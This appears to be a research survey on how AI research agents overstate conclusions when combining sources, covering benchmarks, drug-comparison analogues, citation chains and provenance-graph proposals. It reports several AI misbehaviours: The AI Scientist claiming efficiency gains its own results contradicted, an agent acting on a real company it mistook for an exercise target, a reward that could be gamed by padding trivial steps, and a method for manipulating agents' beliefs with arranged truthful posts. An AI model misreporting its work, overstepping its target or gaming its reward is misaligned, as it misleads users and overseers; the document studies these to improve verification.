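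These percentages also depend on the questions, which all came from benchmarks. Singha Roy and colleagues kept only the questions from DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics that require a synthesis of the literature and have no single correct answer. Smoothing was more pronounced in overviews of a topic and in answers to questions about which of two approaches was more promising, since those questions push a system to choose one. People who mostly look up single facts would probably encounter fewer smoothed conclusions. The expert questions in *DeepTRACE* are closer to real use, but that audit doesn't score conclusions.

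Smoothing also includes errors that do not come from combining sources. Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns. In unsupported composition, a report joins separate findings into a stronger claim, as with the three techniques for faster models. In scope expansion, it drops the conditions under which a result holds, which can happen with a single source. In premature closure, it uses words such as "definitively" when the evidence leaves a question open. The paper gives no separate rates for these patterns, so the share of conclusions that fail because of how they combine sources could be much lower than the share scored 3 or more.

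It could also be higher in some reports, because the method is designed to detect overstatement. A conclusion that mixes up two people, divides figures from different years or counts one survey twice may get a high score only if the agents quote the details that reveal the mistake. The study did not plant such errors to see how many the method would find.

### Tracing an error to one agent

Scores for finished reports do not show where an error began. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* tries to find where errors began in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher condenses web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

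The study's joint check uses only the material that an agent received, so it doesn't count an error against an agent that repeated it from an earlier one. The study still records a citation mistake if a supported sentence relies on uncited material, has no citation, or has too few citations. For instance, an AI-Q researcher wrote that PwC's US firm would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, or about 0.5% of its annual fee income. It cited a press release that gives the investment but not the percentage, which came from other documents. The study records this as an incomplete citation, not an unsupported claim.

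Agents that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences or excerpts sampled. In AI-Q, the search summaries that covered several pages at once had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, and the researchers' notes had mistakes in 70.8%. Unsupported claims made up 79% of the mistakes in the notes, so about 56% of the sampled sentences in the notes lacked support.

These figures suggest that many errors enter when an agent first combines pages, but the comparison isn't controlled. An outside search service writes AI-Q's multi-page summaries, and its researchers use a small model. Differences between the models could explain much of the gap.

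The study also traced errors backwards from the final reports and attributed 84.7% of them to the orchestrator in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. The tracing stops at the first faulty step it reaches, which is the last one to occur. If a researcher and the orchestrator both distorted a claim, the study attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

Most of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent concerned citations. Unsupported claims made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and 95% of those in the final reports of TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. The study puts faulty combinations and plain inventions in the same category, so it is unclear how many of these claims were faulty combinations. The judge may also have missed some overstatements, because its instructions count a sentence as fully supported if "most information" in it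 is supported. The method agreed with the final human verdict on 76% of a set of 50 sentences.

A simple change to AI-Q gave the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researcher agents' notes, removing one of the steps where agents combine sources. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and report quality hardly changed. Each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain is uncertain.

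### Errors during the research

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined six systems, five commercial and one open-source from Salesforce. They reconstructed each system's plans, searches and interim summaries from what it displayed to users, then split the plans into single actions and the summaries into single claims. They look for four types of error:

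- grounding errors, where a claim has no support in the retrieved documents or cites the wrong ones
- neglect of relevant evidence that the system has retrieved
- failures to follow the question, such as ignoring one of its conditions
- propagation, where a later action builds on an earlier false claim

Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong document. The systems ignored 4% to 28% of the conditions in the questions. Grok did not display its plans, so this range and the one for propagation cover five systems. The rates are not typical of ordinary use, because the researchers chose 75 of the 100 questions for having led two other agents to make many errors, and designed the other 25 to have no answer.

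Errors early in the research can affect everything that follows. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the process. This is partly because the researchers link each error only to later ones, so the starting points tend to be early. Errors also rarely propagated directly into later actions, affecting 0.2% to 1.8% of them.

Zhan and colleagues' results on neglected evidence may help explain smoothing. They grouped retrieved passages with similar content and compared large and small groups among the most relevant quarter. The systems used nothing from 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, and they used less of what they found late in the process. Such a system could easily miss a limitation that only one source mentions, while relying on a claim that ten pages repeat. However, a group counts as used if the system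 used any passage in it, so a large group has more chances to count, which could account for some of the difference.

The 25 unanswerable questions test whether a system's final answer is right, which citation audits can't establish. The researchers made them by changing a detail, such as a date, in answerable questions so that nothing could meet all the conditions. Any answer other than "there is none" is a false conclusion. Each system had two attempts at each question and needed only one correct response. Gemini identified none of the 25 as unanswerable, Grok identified 2, OpenAI 7 and Perplexity 8. Qwen identified 18 and Salesforce 20, but neither correctly answered any of the 25 comparable answerable questions, so their success seems to reflect a general tendency to report finding nothing.

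## Cases in which a combined conclusion was later tested

SmoothScore compares a conclusion with the documents it is based on. Some combined conclusions can also be compared with independent evidence, such as a trial that directly tests the same question.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which the blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow, usually in the cold. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson inferred from published articles that fish oil might help them.

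*EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for finding such links, describes his steps. He searched for articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was more viscous (thicker) than normal and their red blood cells less flexible. He then searched the literature on these blood properties for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelets tend to clump more in Raynaud's patients and that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces clumping.

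Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that they lie in separate fields whose researchers are unaware of one another, so the two literatures have no articles in common. *MKEM* adds that neither literature alone makes the combined finding apparent. A rule that a single source must be sufficient to support a claim, like the one Chen and colleagues use, would therefore have rejected Swanson's conclusion.

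The result of a joint check would depend on how the conclusion is worded. Together, the articles support the claim that fish oil changes the blood in the opposite direction to the abnormalities in Raynaud's patients, but they do not establish that it helps those patients. That conclusion needs several further assumptions, for example that thick blood contributes to the attacks rather than merely accompanying them, and that the effect of fish oil is large enough to matter. The articles could support Swanson's claim that fish oil "might help", but *EpiphaNet* calls the connection "therapeutically useful", which only a trial in patients can establish.

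Two-step chains of accurate statements are also very common. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that starts from one topic and ranks the others that connect to it only through intermediate topics. For Raynaud's, fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared intermediates and 1,512th by a statistical measure of association. For migraine, magnesium, another link Swanson proposed, ranked 166th and 458th. Swanson did not find his links by ranking candidates this way, and fish oil scored lower than the researchers expected. Even so, about a thousand other topics shared at least as many intermediates with Raynaud's. Such a chain is therefore a reason to test an idea, and an AI system that reported every one as a finding would probably often be wrong.

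### Comparing two drugs through a third treatment

Medicine offers a better measure of how often combined conclusions prove correct. Doctors often need to know which of two drugs works better when few or no trials have compared them directly. Researchers then compare the drugs indirectly, using trials that tested each one against the same third treatment, often a placebo.

Comparing the success rates of two drugs tested in separate trials can mislead. *Treatment Comparison in Rheumatoid Arthritis* explains that part of a success rate comes from the placebo effect, and that patients in one trial may have had a better outlook from the start. The odds of recovery are the share of patients who recover divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is the odds on the drug divided by the odds on placebo.

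| Trial | Recovered on drug | Recovered on placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60% | 40% | 1.5 ÷ 0.67 = 2.25 |
| Drug C | 50% | 20% | 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 |

More patients recovered on A than on C, but A's patients also did better on placebo. An indirect comparison uses only each drug's advantage over placebo:

*odds ratio of A against C = odds ratio of A against placebo ÷ odds ratio of C against placebo*

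This gives 2.25 ÷ 4, or about 0.56, so C appears to be the better drug. A report that concludes from the 60% and the 50% that A works better is probably wrong, even though it cites both figures accurately.

The indirect comparison has its own bridging assumption, which Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021) call transitivity in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*. Transitivity requires the trials of each drug to be similar in whatever changes how well the treatments work, such as the severity of the disease.

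Suppose A and C are equally effective, each with an odds ratio of 4 against placebo in mild disease and 2 in severe disease. If the trials of A enrolled only severe cases and the trials of C only mild ones, the formula gives 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so C wrongly appears better.

### How often direct and indirect comparisons disagree

When trials have compared all three pairs of treatments, researchers can check the indirect answer against the direct one. *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2011) did this for 112 networks, or groups of trials. Most came from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. The networks contained 1,552 trials with about 479,000 patients, and no trial counted towards both the direct and the indirect answer in its network.

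The two answers differed significantly in 16 networks, or 14% (95% confidence interval 9% to 22%). At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce five or six such cases. Disagreement was more common in some kinds of network:

| Networks | Significant disagreement |
|---|---|
| 3–5 trials | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| 6–9 trials | 5 of 27 (19%) |
| 10–14 trials | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| 15 or more trials | 0 of 34 |
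| Subjectively assessed outcome | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Objectively assessed outcome | 8 of 83 (10%) |

Song and colleagues suggest that trials with subjective outcomes are more open to bias, and that small trials may be more likely to be published if their results are positive. Real differences between the patients in different trials could also cause disagreement. The study was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

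Disagreement was also more common when at least one method found a significant difference between the treatments (15 of 48 networks, compared with 1 of 64). This is expected because two estimates close to "no difference" must also be close to each other.

The direct answer may be the wrong one, for example if the researchers running a trial of a new drug favour it. The 14% is therefore not an error rate for indirect comparisons. In the 65 networks that compared a newer or more intensive treatment with an older or milder one, neither direct nor indirect comparisons consistently showed a larger advantage for the newer treatment. In one network, on two gels for the skin condition rosacea, the direct and indirect comparisons both showed a significant difference but in opposite directions, and the direct evidence came from a single trial.

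The lack of a significant disagreement between a direct and an indirect comparison does not show that they agree. With the same number of patients, a direct comparison is four times as precise as an indirect one. If each method has 1,000 patients, each half of the indirect comparison has only 500 and therefore twice the variance. Adding the variances of the two halves gives four times the variance of the direct comparison. Indirect comparisons found only 13 of the 39 significant differences that direct comparisons found.

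Veroniki and colleagues later tested 201 larger networks, each with at least four treatments and typically about 20 trials. Testing each network as a whole, they found significant inconsistency in 28, again 14%. At a looser significance threshold of 10%, they found it in 39, or about one in five.

They also estimated how many networks were truly inconsistent. If *s* is that share and *p* is the chance that the test detects a real inconsistency, the share of positive results should be:

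*0.14 = p × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)*

*s* is 12% if the test detects 80% of real inconsistencies, and 20% if it detects only half. These are shares of whole networks, and an inconsistent network may still contain many sound comparisons.

The newer study found no clear association between inconsistency and the type of outcome. It found only a weak association with the number of trials, in the opposite direction to the earlier result. Veroniki and colleagues think this is because more trials make inconsistency easier to detect. The overall rate of disagreement is therefore better established than its causes.

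It is also hard to predict which comparisons will fail. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013) concluded that scores rating how similar the trials are do not predict discrepancies between the two methods accurately enough. A reviewer who checks trials for obvious differences may therefore miss the ones that matter.

These rates come from randomised trials, analysed with a method that compares each drug with its own control group. Song and colleagues also checked the original reviews for clear reasons not to make an indirect comparison. An AI system that compares figures from unrelated web pages often lacks such safeguards, so its conclusions may fail more often, though neither study tested this.

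### Medical answers that omit the context

No comparable rates exist for AI search answers. The documented cases show that the error happens and what harm it can do, but not how often it happens, because people tend to notice and report the harmful cases.

In their position paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Wong and colleagues tested Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that appear above search results) and the search engine Perplexity with 178 health queries. They designed the queries to look like ordinary searches that might produce misleading answers.

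Thirty-nine of the queries concerned 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial. When Wong and colleagues searched for only a condition's name, every answer mentioned the controversy. When they asked for its symptoms, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned it, even though the original sources discussed it. An answer can accurately list the symptoms people attribute to a condition and still lead a patient to conclude that the condition is an established disease.

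The wording of a question also affected which sources the systems used. The researchers asked why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. Of all the pages cited in each pair of answers, an average of 16% appeared in both answers for Google and 31% for Perplexity. When both answers cited the same page, they used very different parts of it. Two patients could therefore get opposite impressions of the same procedure from answers with accurate citations.

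Answers about complications rarely gave the reader a way to judge the risk. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's included any statistics on how rare the complications were, and only 6% and 10%, respectively, mentioned the procedure's benefits.

In one example, an answer to someone deciding whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer stated, with a citation, that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. The source did report this, but it also reported that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations. A reader looking for a recommendation could easily take the patients' motive as one and conclude that the operation would protect them. A citation check would pass the sentence because patients do give that reason.

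Another answer described a "significant increase" in a diabetes statistic that had risen from 10.3% to 11.6%. The increase was statistically significant, which means that chance was unlikely to explain it, but many patients would take "significant" to mean large.

Wong and colleagues discuss the objection that a search engine should answer the question it receives. A patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested context makes an answer longer and takes control away from the user. They reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, even when they know a lot about health, and that answers that seem to come from reputable sources can strengthen those beliefs.

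That reply is more persuasive for disputed diagnoses, where the missing fact changes the meaning of the whole answer, than for someone who has already decided on an operation and wants to know the risks. The researchers used GPT-4o to label whether the answers mentioned controversies, statistics and benefits, and checked a sample of the labels. They did not measure what patients concluded from the answers. Both search products have changed since the study.

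### A summary that confused two people

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a Google AI Overview about him. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), MacIsaac says in his lawsuit that the summary falsely described him as a convicted sex offender listed on the national register. The First Nation apologised publicly. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* quotes its statement that an AI-assisted search had "mistakenly associated you with offenses unrelated to you".

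MacIsaac says the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. If so, the error resembles those in the biographies that Chiang and Lee studied, which present facts about several people as facts about one. The articles about the other man and the pages about the musician could all be accurate, even though the combination was false and seriously harmful.

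The two news reports do not identify the articles or the links in the summary, so it is unclear whether a citation check would have caught the error. A judge comparing the summary with an article might have accepted the claim if the article gave only the last name, but a careful judge should have rejected it if the article gave a different first name.

MacIsaac lost the concert and said he feared for his safety when he next went on stage. He is suing Google for $1.5 million. As of May 2026, no court had tested his claims, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reported that Google had not filed a response. In December, a Google spokesperson said the company uses cases where the feature misinterprets web content to improve its systems.

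### Plausible connections between true facts

AI agents also act on combined conclusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a real company for the fictional target of an exercise because the two shared a name and the real one was reachable. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that neither fact established that the company was part of the exercise, although the agent had also been falsely told that it had no internet access.

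Hu and colleagues tested whether someone could provoke such inferences deliberately. They took 1,090 rumours from Twitter discussions of six events. For each rumour, language models selected truthful material and arranged it into a series of posts that suggested the rumour without presenting it as fact. Another model then read the posts, wrote a report on what had happened, and judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

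In one example about the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. In another example, about a Sydney café siege, the posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages, assuming that everyone in the count was one.

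Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs. A "rumour" in this dataset is not necessarily false, so this figure measures how often models accepted conclusions that no single post established, not how often they were wrong. It also depends heavily on how the posts were arranged. Models accepted the Charlie Hebdo rumours in 77.0% of runs under the full procedure, but in 26.8% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt.

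## Writing out the chain from sources to conclusion

The posts about Charlie Hebdo did not give the order of the deaths, so the model's claim about who died first must have rested on an assumption. Readers could not see that assumption in the conclusion. A citation chain makes such assumptions visible by recording them alongside the sources and reasoning steps that lead to a conclusion.

### What a chain must record

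Each premise in a chain needs a source. Each bridging assumption needs a source too, or a mark showing that it has none. Each step of reasoning or arithmetic needs the numbers of the earlier lines it uses. Here is the false argument about the medical device in this form:

| Line | Statement | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device had 12 incidents in 2021 | premise | health agency's page |
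| 2 | The device had 3 million users in 2025 | premise | maker's page |
| 3 | The number of users was the same in 2021 | assumption | (blank) |
| 4 | The incidents and the users come from the same countries | assumption | (blank) |
| 5 | 12 ÷ 3 million = 4 incidents per million users in 2021 | arithmetic | lines 1–4 |
| 6 | The rival had 8 incidents per million users | premise | a page on the rival |
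| 7 | Both rates count the same kinds of incident | assumption | (blank) |
| 8 | The device is safer than the rival | reasoning | lines 5–7 |

A citation audit would pass lines 1, 2 and 6. Because the space beside line 3 is blank, a reviewer can see that they need to look for the number of users in 2021. If they find that it was 0.6 million, line 5 becomes 20 per million and line 8 no longer follows.

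The chain can also show how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion changes. The device has a lower rate than its rival only if it had more than 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 million users in 2021. The reviewer can therefore reject line 8 with a rough estimate of less than a million users, without an exact count.

Each premise should include the passage it comes from and enough context to compare it with the other premises. Reynolds's five fields (object, population, conditions, outcome and period) would provide that context. If the period was "2021" for one premise and "2025" for another, a simple program could flag the mismatch even if the chain's author had missed it.

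A verifier can check each line separately, and Liu and colleagues found that verifiers did better when given the relations between facts. But more checks produce more false alarms. A verifier that wrongly flagged 10% of true lines, about the *AtomCite* checker's rate on the simplest claims, would flag at least one of the three premises and two steps in about 41% of sound chains like this one (1 − 0.9⁵), if its mistakes were independent. The reviewer can then recheck the flagged line instead of deleting the whole conclusion.

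### A proposal for provenance graphs

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents store such a record as a provenance graph, a network whose nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims. A source node holds an address, an excerpt and a timestamp. A reasoning node holds the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made it. Each link records that one node supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another.

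They argue that ordinary logs are not enough because they record what an agent did but not why it drew a conclusion. Their main example is an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana. According to their account, the system was asked to make training a neural network more efficient. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and its paper still claimed better training efficiency. The logs showed which code had run, but the evaluators needed hours to work out how the system had inferred higher efficiency from higher accuracy.

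The proposal includes four measures. The first two are:

*coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims*

*soundness = claim–source pairs in which the cited source supports the claim ÷ all such pairs*

The third is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports, and the fourth is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim, given the graph and the sources.

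The false device rate would score the same as the correct one on the first two measures. A graph with the incident count, the user count and the rate would have 100% coverage, because each has a path to a source. If the rate cites both pages, the graph has four pairs of a claim and a source. The source supports the claim in two of them, so soundness would be 50%, as it would be with the correct rate of 20 per million. The links can record how strongly each reasoning step is supported, but the soundness measure uses only the pairs, so it misses the same error as a per-citation audit.

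Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating the expert's time automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim. A chain that leaves out its assumptions would then look easier to verify than one that lists them.

This is a proposal without experiments. In its worked example, a conventional system has a coverage of 0.33 and a soundness of 0.25, while a system with a provenance graph scores 1.0 on both. These numbers only illustrate the formulas.

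### Separate links for calculation and interpretation

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, built and tested a system of this kind for agents that analyse tables of data by writing and running code. Its graph has three kinds of link:

- Computation links show which data the code used to calculate each value. The system records them automatically.
- Grounding links connect a calculated value to a sentence that states what it means.
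- Derivation links connect a new claim to the earlier claims it follows from, with a written justification.

If the agent calculated the device rate, the system would automatically trace the result to the 12 and the 3 million. The agent would then attach a sentence such as "The device had 4 incidents per million users in 2021". The system would accept that sentence because it checks only that the value exists. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading description can pass this check, but a reviewer would at least know which link to inspect.

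During training, a second model judges each step by whether the derived claim follows from its premises and justification taken together. A sound step earns 1 point, an unsound one loses half a point, and the agent receives the average. An agent could therefore hide a bad step by adding trivial ones. One unsound step alone scores −0.5, but adding two obvious sound steps raises the average to (1 + 1 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5.

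The researchers tested the system on four benchmarks. In the table below, the overall score measures answer quality, and the grounding rate is the share of an answer's claims that a judge can recover from the evidence the system shows.

| System | Overall score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph, 8 billion parameters | 73.7 | 87.6% |
| Same, without practice on complete solutions | 37.8 | 95.0% |
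| Same, without reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| Same, rewarded only for the outcome | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus with a Python tool | 73.2 | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with a Python tool | 72.0 | 78.5% |

VeriGraph matched a much larger commercial model on answers and had the highest grounding rate of the complete systems, about 9 percentage points above GPT-5.4, the next best. (The 14-point lead given in the paper is over Claude 4.5 Opus.) Part of VeriGraph's lead may come from the format, since a claim is easier to find in a graph made of claims than in code and its output.

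The second row shows that good grounding doesn't guarantee good answers. That version was trained to build single links but not to solve whole problems. It had the highest grounding rate in the table but about half the full system's overall score. In the last VeriGraph row, where the researchers rewarded only the outcome, both scores fell below those of the version with no reinforcement learning.

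These benchmarks also differ quite a bit from web research. The closest is a set of 100 tasks that combine tables with written documents. VeriGraph scored 3.31 for content on these tasks, while models that answered directly, without tools or a graph, scored between 4.49 and 4.82. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for flowing prose and note that other agents with tools also scored lower. This can't fully explain the gap, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a Python tool still scored 4.55.

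### Naming the kind of support

A simpler idea is to label how each sentence relates to its sources. A reader could then check quotations quickly and spend more time on inferences.

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. A model must find the source sentences behind each sentence of a text and label each relation as quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference or other. Eight graduate students spent about 510 hours correcting and completing labels that GPT-4o drafted for 5,199 sentences in English and Chinese.

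The best of 11 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 51 out of 100 overall for finding the sources and labelling the relations. Inference was especially hard to recognize. After a search program picked out likely source sentences, GPT-4o correctly labelled 299 of 672 inferences (44%) and mislabelled another 311 as compression. Of the 979 relations it labelled as inferences, 680 were something else. A reviewer who relied on these labels would miss more than half of the inferences and spend most of the time on sentences that contain none.

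Newer models may do better, but the categories are also hard to separate. Human annotators' agreement on the type of relation ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels also don't show whether an inference is sound, and the test can't measure this because its texts come from existing collections and, according to the researchers, contain no hallucinations.

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose finer labels, including one for support that depends on extra assumptions. For example, "a cat sat on a mat" supports "an animal sat on the mat" only with the harmless assumption that a cat is an animal. They also describe an AI system that repeated "total revenue" from a company report as "revenue". Either term may differ from what the user meant, and a reader who saw only a citation would have no reason to ask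 whether it did.

They suggest using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from its grounds and from the warrant that connects them. A bridging assumption is part of the warrant. But their paper is a call for research and has no experimental results. They leave open how to label a claim whose support is spread over several documents, the case that matters most for combined conclusions.

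None of the four designs has a line like line 3 of the device chain, with a blank for the missing source:

| Design | Where an unsourced assumption could go | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rasheed and colleagues | in the text of a reasoning step | none (proposal) |
| Jin and colleagues | in the justification for a derived claim | four data analysis benchmarks |
| Zhu, Xiao and colleagues | nowhere | a labelling test with 11 models |
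| Sarkar and colleagues | in a label showing that the support depends on assumptions | none (proposal) |

Under VeriGraph's rules, a conclusion counts as verifiable only if every claim behind it traces back to the data. This discourages writing down an unsourced assumption, because including one makes the conclusion count as unverifiable.

### Assumptions missing from the chain

An AI system that overlooked an assumption while writing its report will probably overlook it again while writing the chain. If it never noticed that the user count was from 2025, it might write line 2 without a year and leave out line 3. The chain would then look complete, and a reader might trust the conclusion more than they would have without the chain.

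Required fields for each premise would help with mismatched dates, places and definitions, because the system would have to fill in details such as the year even if it had not detected a problem. The fields would not help with Reynolds's example of lawyers who check AI drafts, where the two studies match in every field but the catch rate depends on which AI system wrote the draft. They also would not reveal a contrary study that the system never found.

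Asking for every assumption isn't practical either. Sarkar and colleagues point out that almost any inference can be said to depend on some unstated premise, so the list could grow without limit. One way to shorten it is to keep only the assumptions that could reverse the conclusion if they were false. For the device, that includes the number of users in 2021 but not the agency's ability to count to 12.

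### Citations chosen after the answer

A chain can also misrepresent how the model reached its conclusion. The model may recall an answer from its training and then attach a source that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes such a citation as correct but unfaithful, because a citation is faithful only if the model used the source to produce the answer.

Since the text looks the same in both cases, the researchers studied the internals of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to add a citation.

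The model's decision to cite depended on many of its parts and relied heavily on matching names. An early part detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Although the question was worded identically in both runs, copying the model's internal values for that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite partly through a process separate from the one that produces the answer.

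The method worked poorly when questions needed several documents. On 6,808 such questions, the model cited exactly the right set 0.1% of the time. Strengthening the parts involved in citation raised this to 2.4%. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because some answers named a document in words, which the scoring did not count. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may cite differently.

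Unfaithful citations can matter when checking a conclusion, because most combined conclusions are not proofs and evidence left out of the chain could weaken them. A mathematical proof is valid even if its author guessed the theorem first, and a citation chain with true premises and sound steps supports its conclusion no matter when someone wrote it. But if a system settles on an answer and then looks for sources that agree, it can easily find five and never look for the sixth that disagrees. Each line of the chain would pass, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the chain how the system had searched. A log of the searches, including those that found opposing evidence, would help the reviewer judge whether the system had looked for disagreement.

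Some citations don't lead to any source. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, so most of these probably never existed. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the share of addresses confirmed as broken fell below 1% for each. The tool tests only whether a page exists, not whether it supports the claim.

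### Rewriting verified statements

Even a chain of verified statements can go wrong if the system rewrites them afterwards. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, describe a method with three stages:

1. A language model drafts an answer from five retrieved passages. A second model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, checks each statement against all the passages it cites, and the system discards statements that fail.
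2. The language model looks at each passage separately and extracts anything else that helps answer the question. The second model checks these statements too.
3. The language model combines all the verified statements into a final answer. It changes their order, removes repetition and merges citations.

The instructions for the third stage require the model to preserve the meaning of the statements, but the method doesn't check whether it does. Suppose the verified statements are that Jon Berg headed the water agency and that the agency approved a pumping station. To make the prose smoother, the model might write, "Under Jon Berg, the agency approved a pumping station", and cite both sources. The earlier checks covered the two original statements but not this sentence.

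The researchers did not measure how often the final stage adds such errors, but their scores are consistent with it adding some. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a citation recall of 81%, so roughly 19% of its final statements lacked full support from their citations, even though everything passed to the third stage had been approved. Differences between the scoring and the earlier checks could also explain some of this gap.

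The same experiment shows that citation quality can be a poor guide to whether answers are correct. Without the checks in the first two stages, citation recall fell to 71%, but the score for correct answers stayed at 41.6%. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several passages. On these, Llama's citation score was higher with VeriCite than with ordinary prompting (21.3 compared with 17.3), but its score for correct answers was lower (8.4% compared with 12.2%). Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters improved on both scores with VeriCite. Qian, Fan and colleagues suggest that their second stage may be poorly suited to such questions. It tests whether each passage is useful by itself, and a passage that supplies only one step of an argument may not seem useful.

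The obvious fix is to check the statements in the final text together. Or the system could show the verified statements unchanged and mark any new connection between them as an inference.

### How much text to cite

A premise cited to a single sentence is quick to check, but that sentence may not contain enough to support it. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a question about a man named Alberic III. In the source paragraph, one sentence names him, and a later one describes the relevant relationship without repeating his name. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with the name, which does not support the answer. Citing the whole paragraph would have included both sentences.

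They tested four models with 585 questions about long documents. They divided each document into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences, which the models cited by number. To avoid putting shorter blocks at a disadvantage, they compared only statements that cited a similar total amount of text.

Citations were usually worst with blocks of one or two sentences and best with blocks of four to eight. For statements by Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) that cited 8 to 15 sentences, the citation score rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. The correctness of the answers hardly changed. With the block size that gave each model its best citations, correctness was between 2.3% lower and 4.4% higher than with single sentences.

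Some of the improvement comes from the scoring. A block counts as relevant if any part of it is, so a longer block can contain irrelevant sentences without losing points. The researchers acknowledge this. The other half of the score, which measures whether the cited blocks together support the statement, does not have this bias. In the one case they analyse in detail, this half of the score was highest with blocks of 8 sentences and fell with blocks of 16.

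For a citation chain, it therefore seems best to cite a whole paragraph and highlight the key sentence. If the health agency gives the year only at the start of a paragraph and reports the 12 incidents three sentences later, quoting only the sentence about the incidents would leave out the year, which readers need in order to notice that the user count is from the wrong year.

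## Checking again with second reviewers and new sources

A citation chain shows what a conclusion rests on, but someone still has to check it. There are three ways to re-verify a finished report. More reviewers can read the same evidence, a reviewer can look up the report's claims in new sources, or a reviewer can search for the bridging assumption itself. They would give different results for the medical device:

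| Method | What it finds | Effect on the false rate of 4 per million |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers read the same two pages | 12 incidents in 2021 and 3 million users in 2025 | a careful reviewer calls the rate unsupported, others may pass it |
| A reviewer looks up the same claims in new sources | pages that confirm both figures, and perhaps an article that repeats the rate | the rate may look better confirmed than before |
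| A reviewer searches for the number of users in 2021 | 0.6 million users | the rate becomes 20 per million and the ranking reverses |

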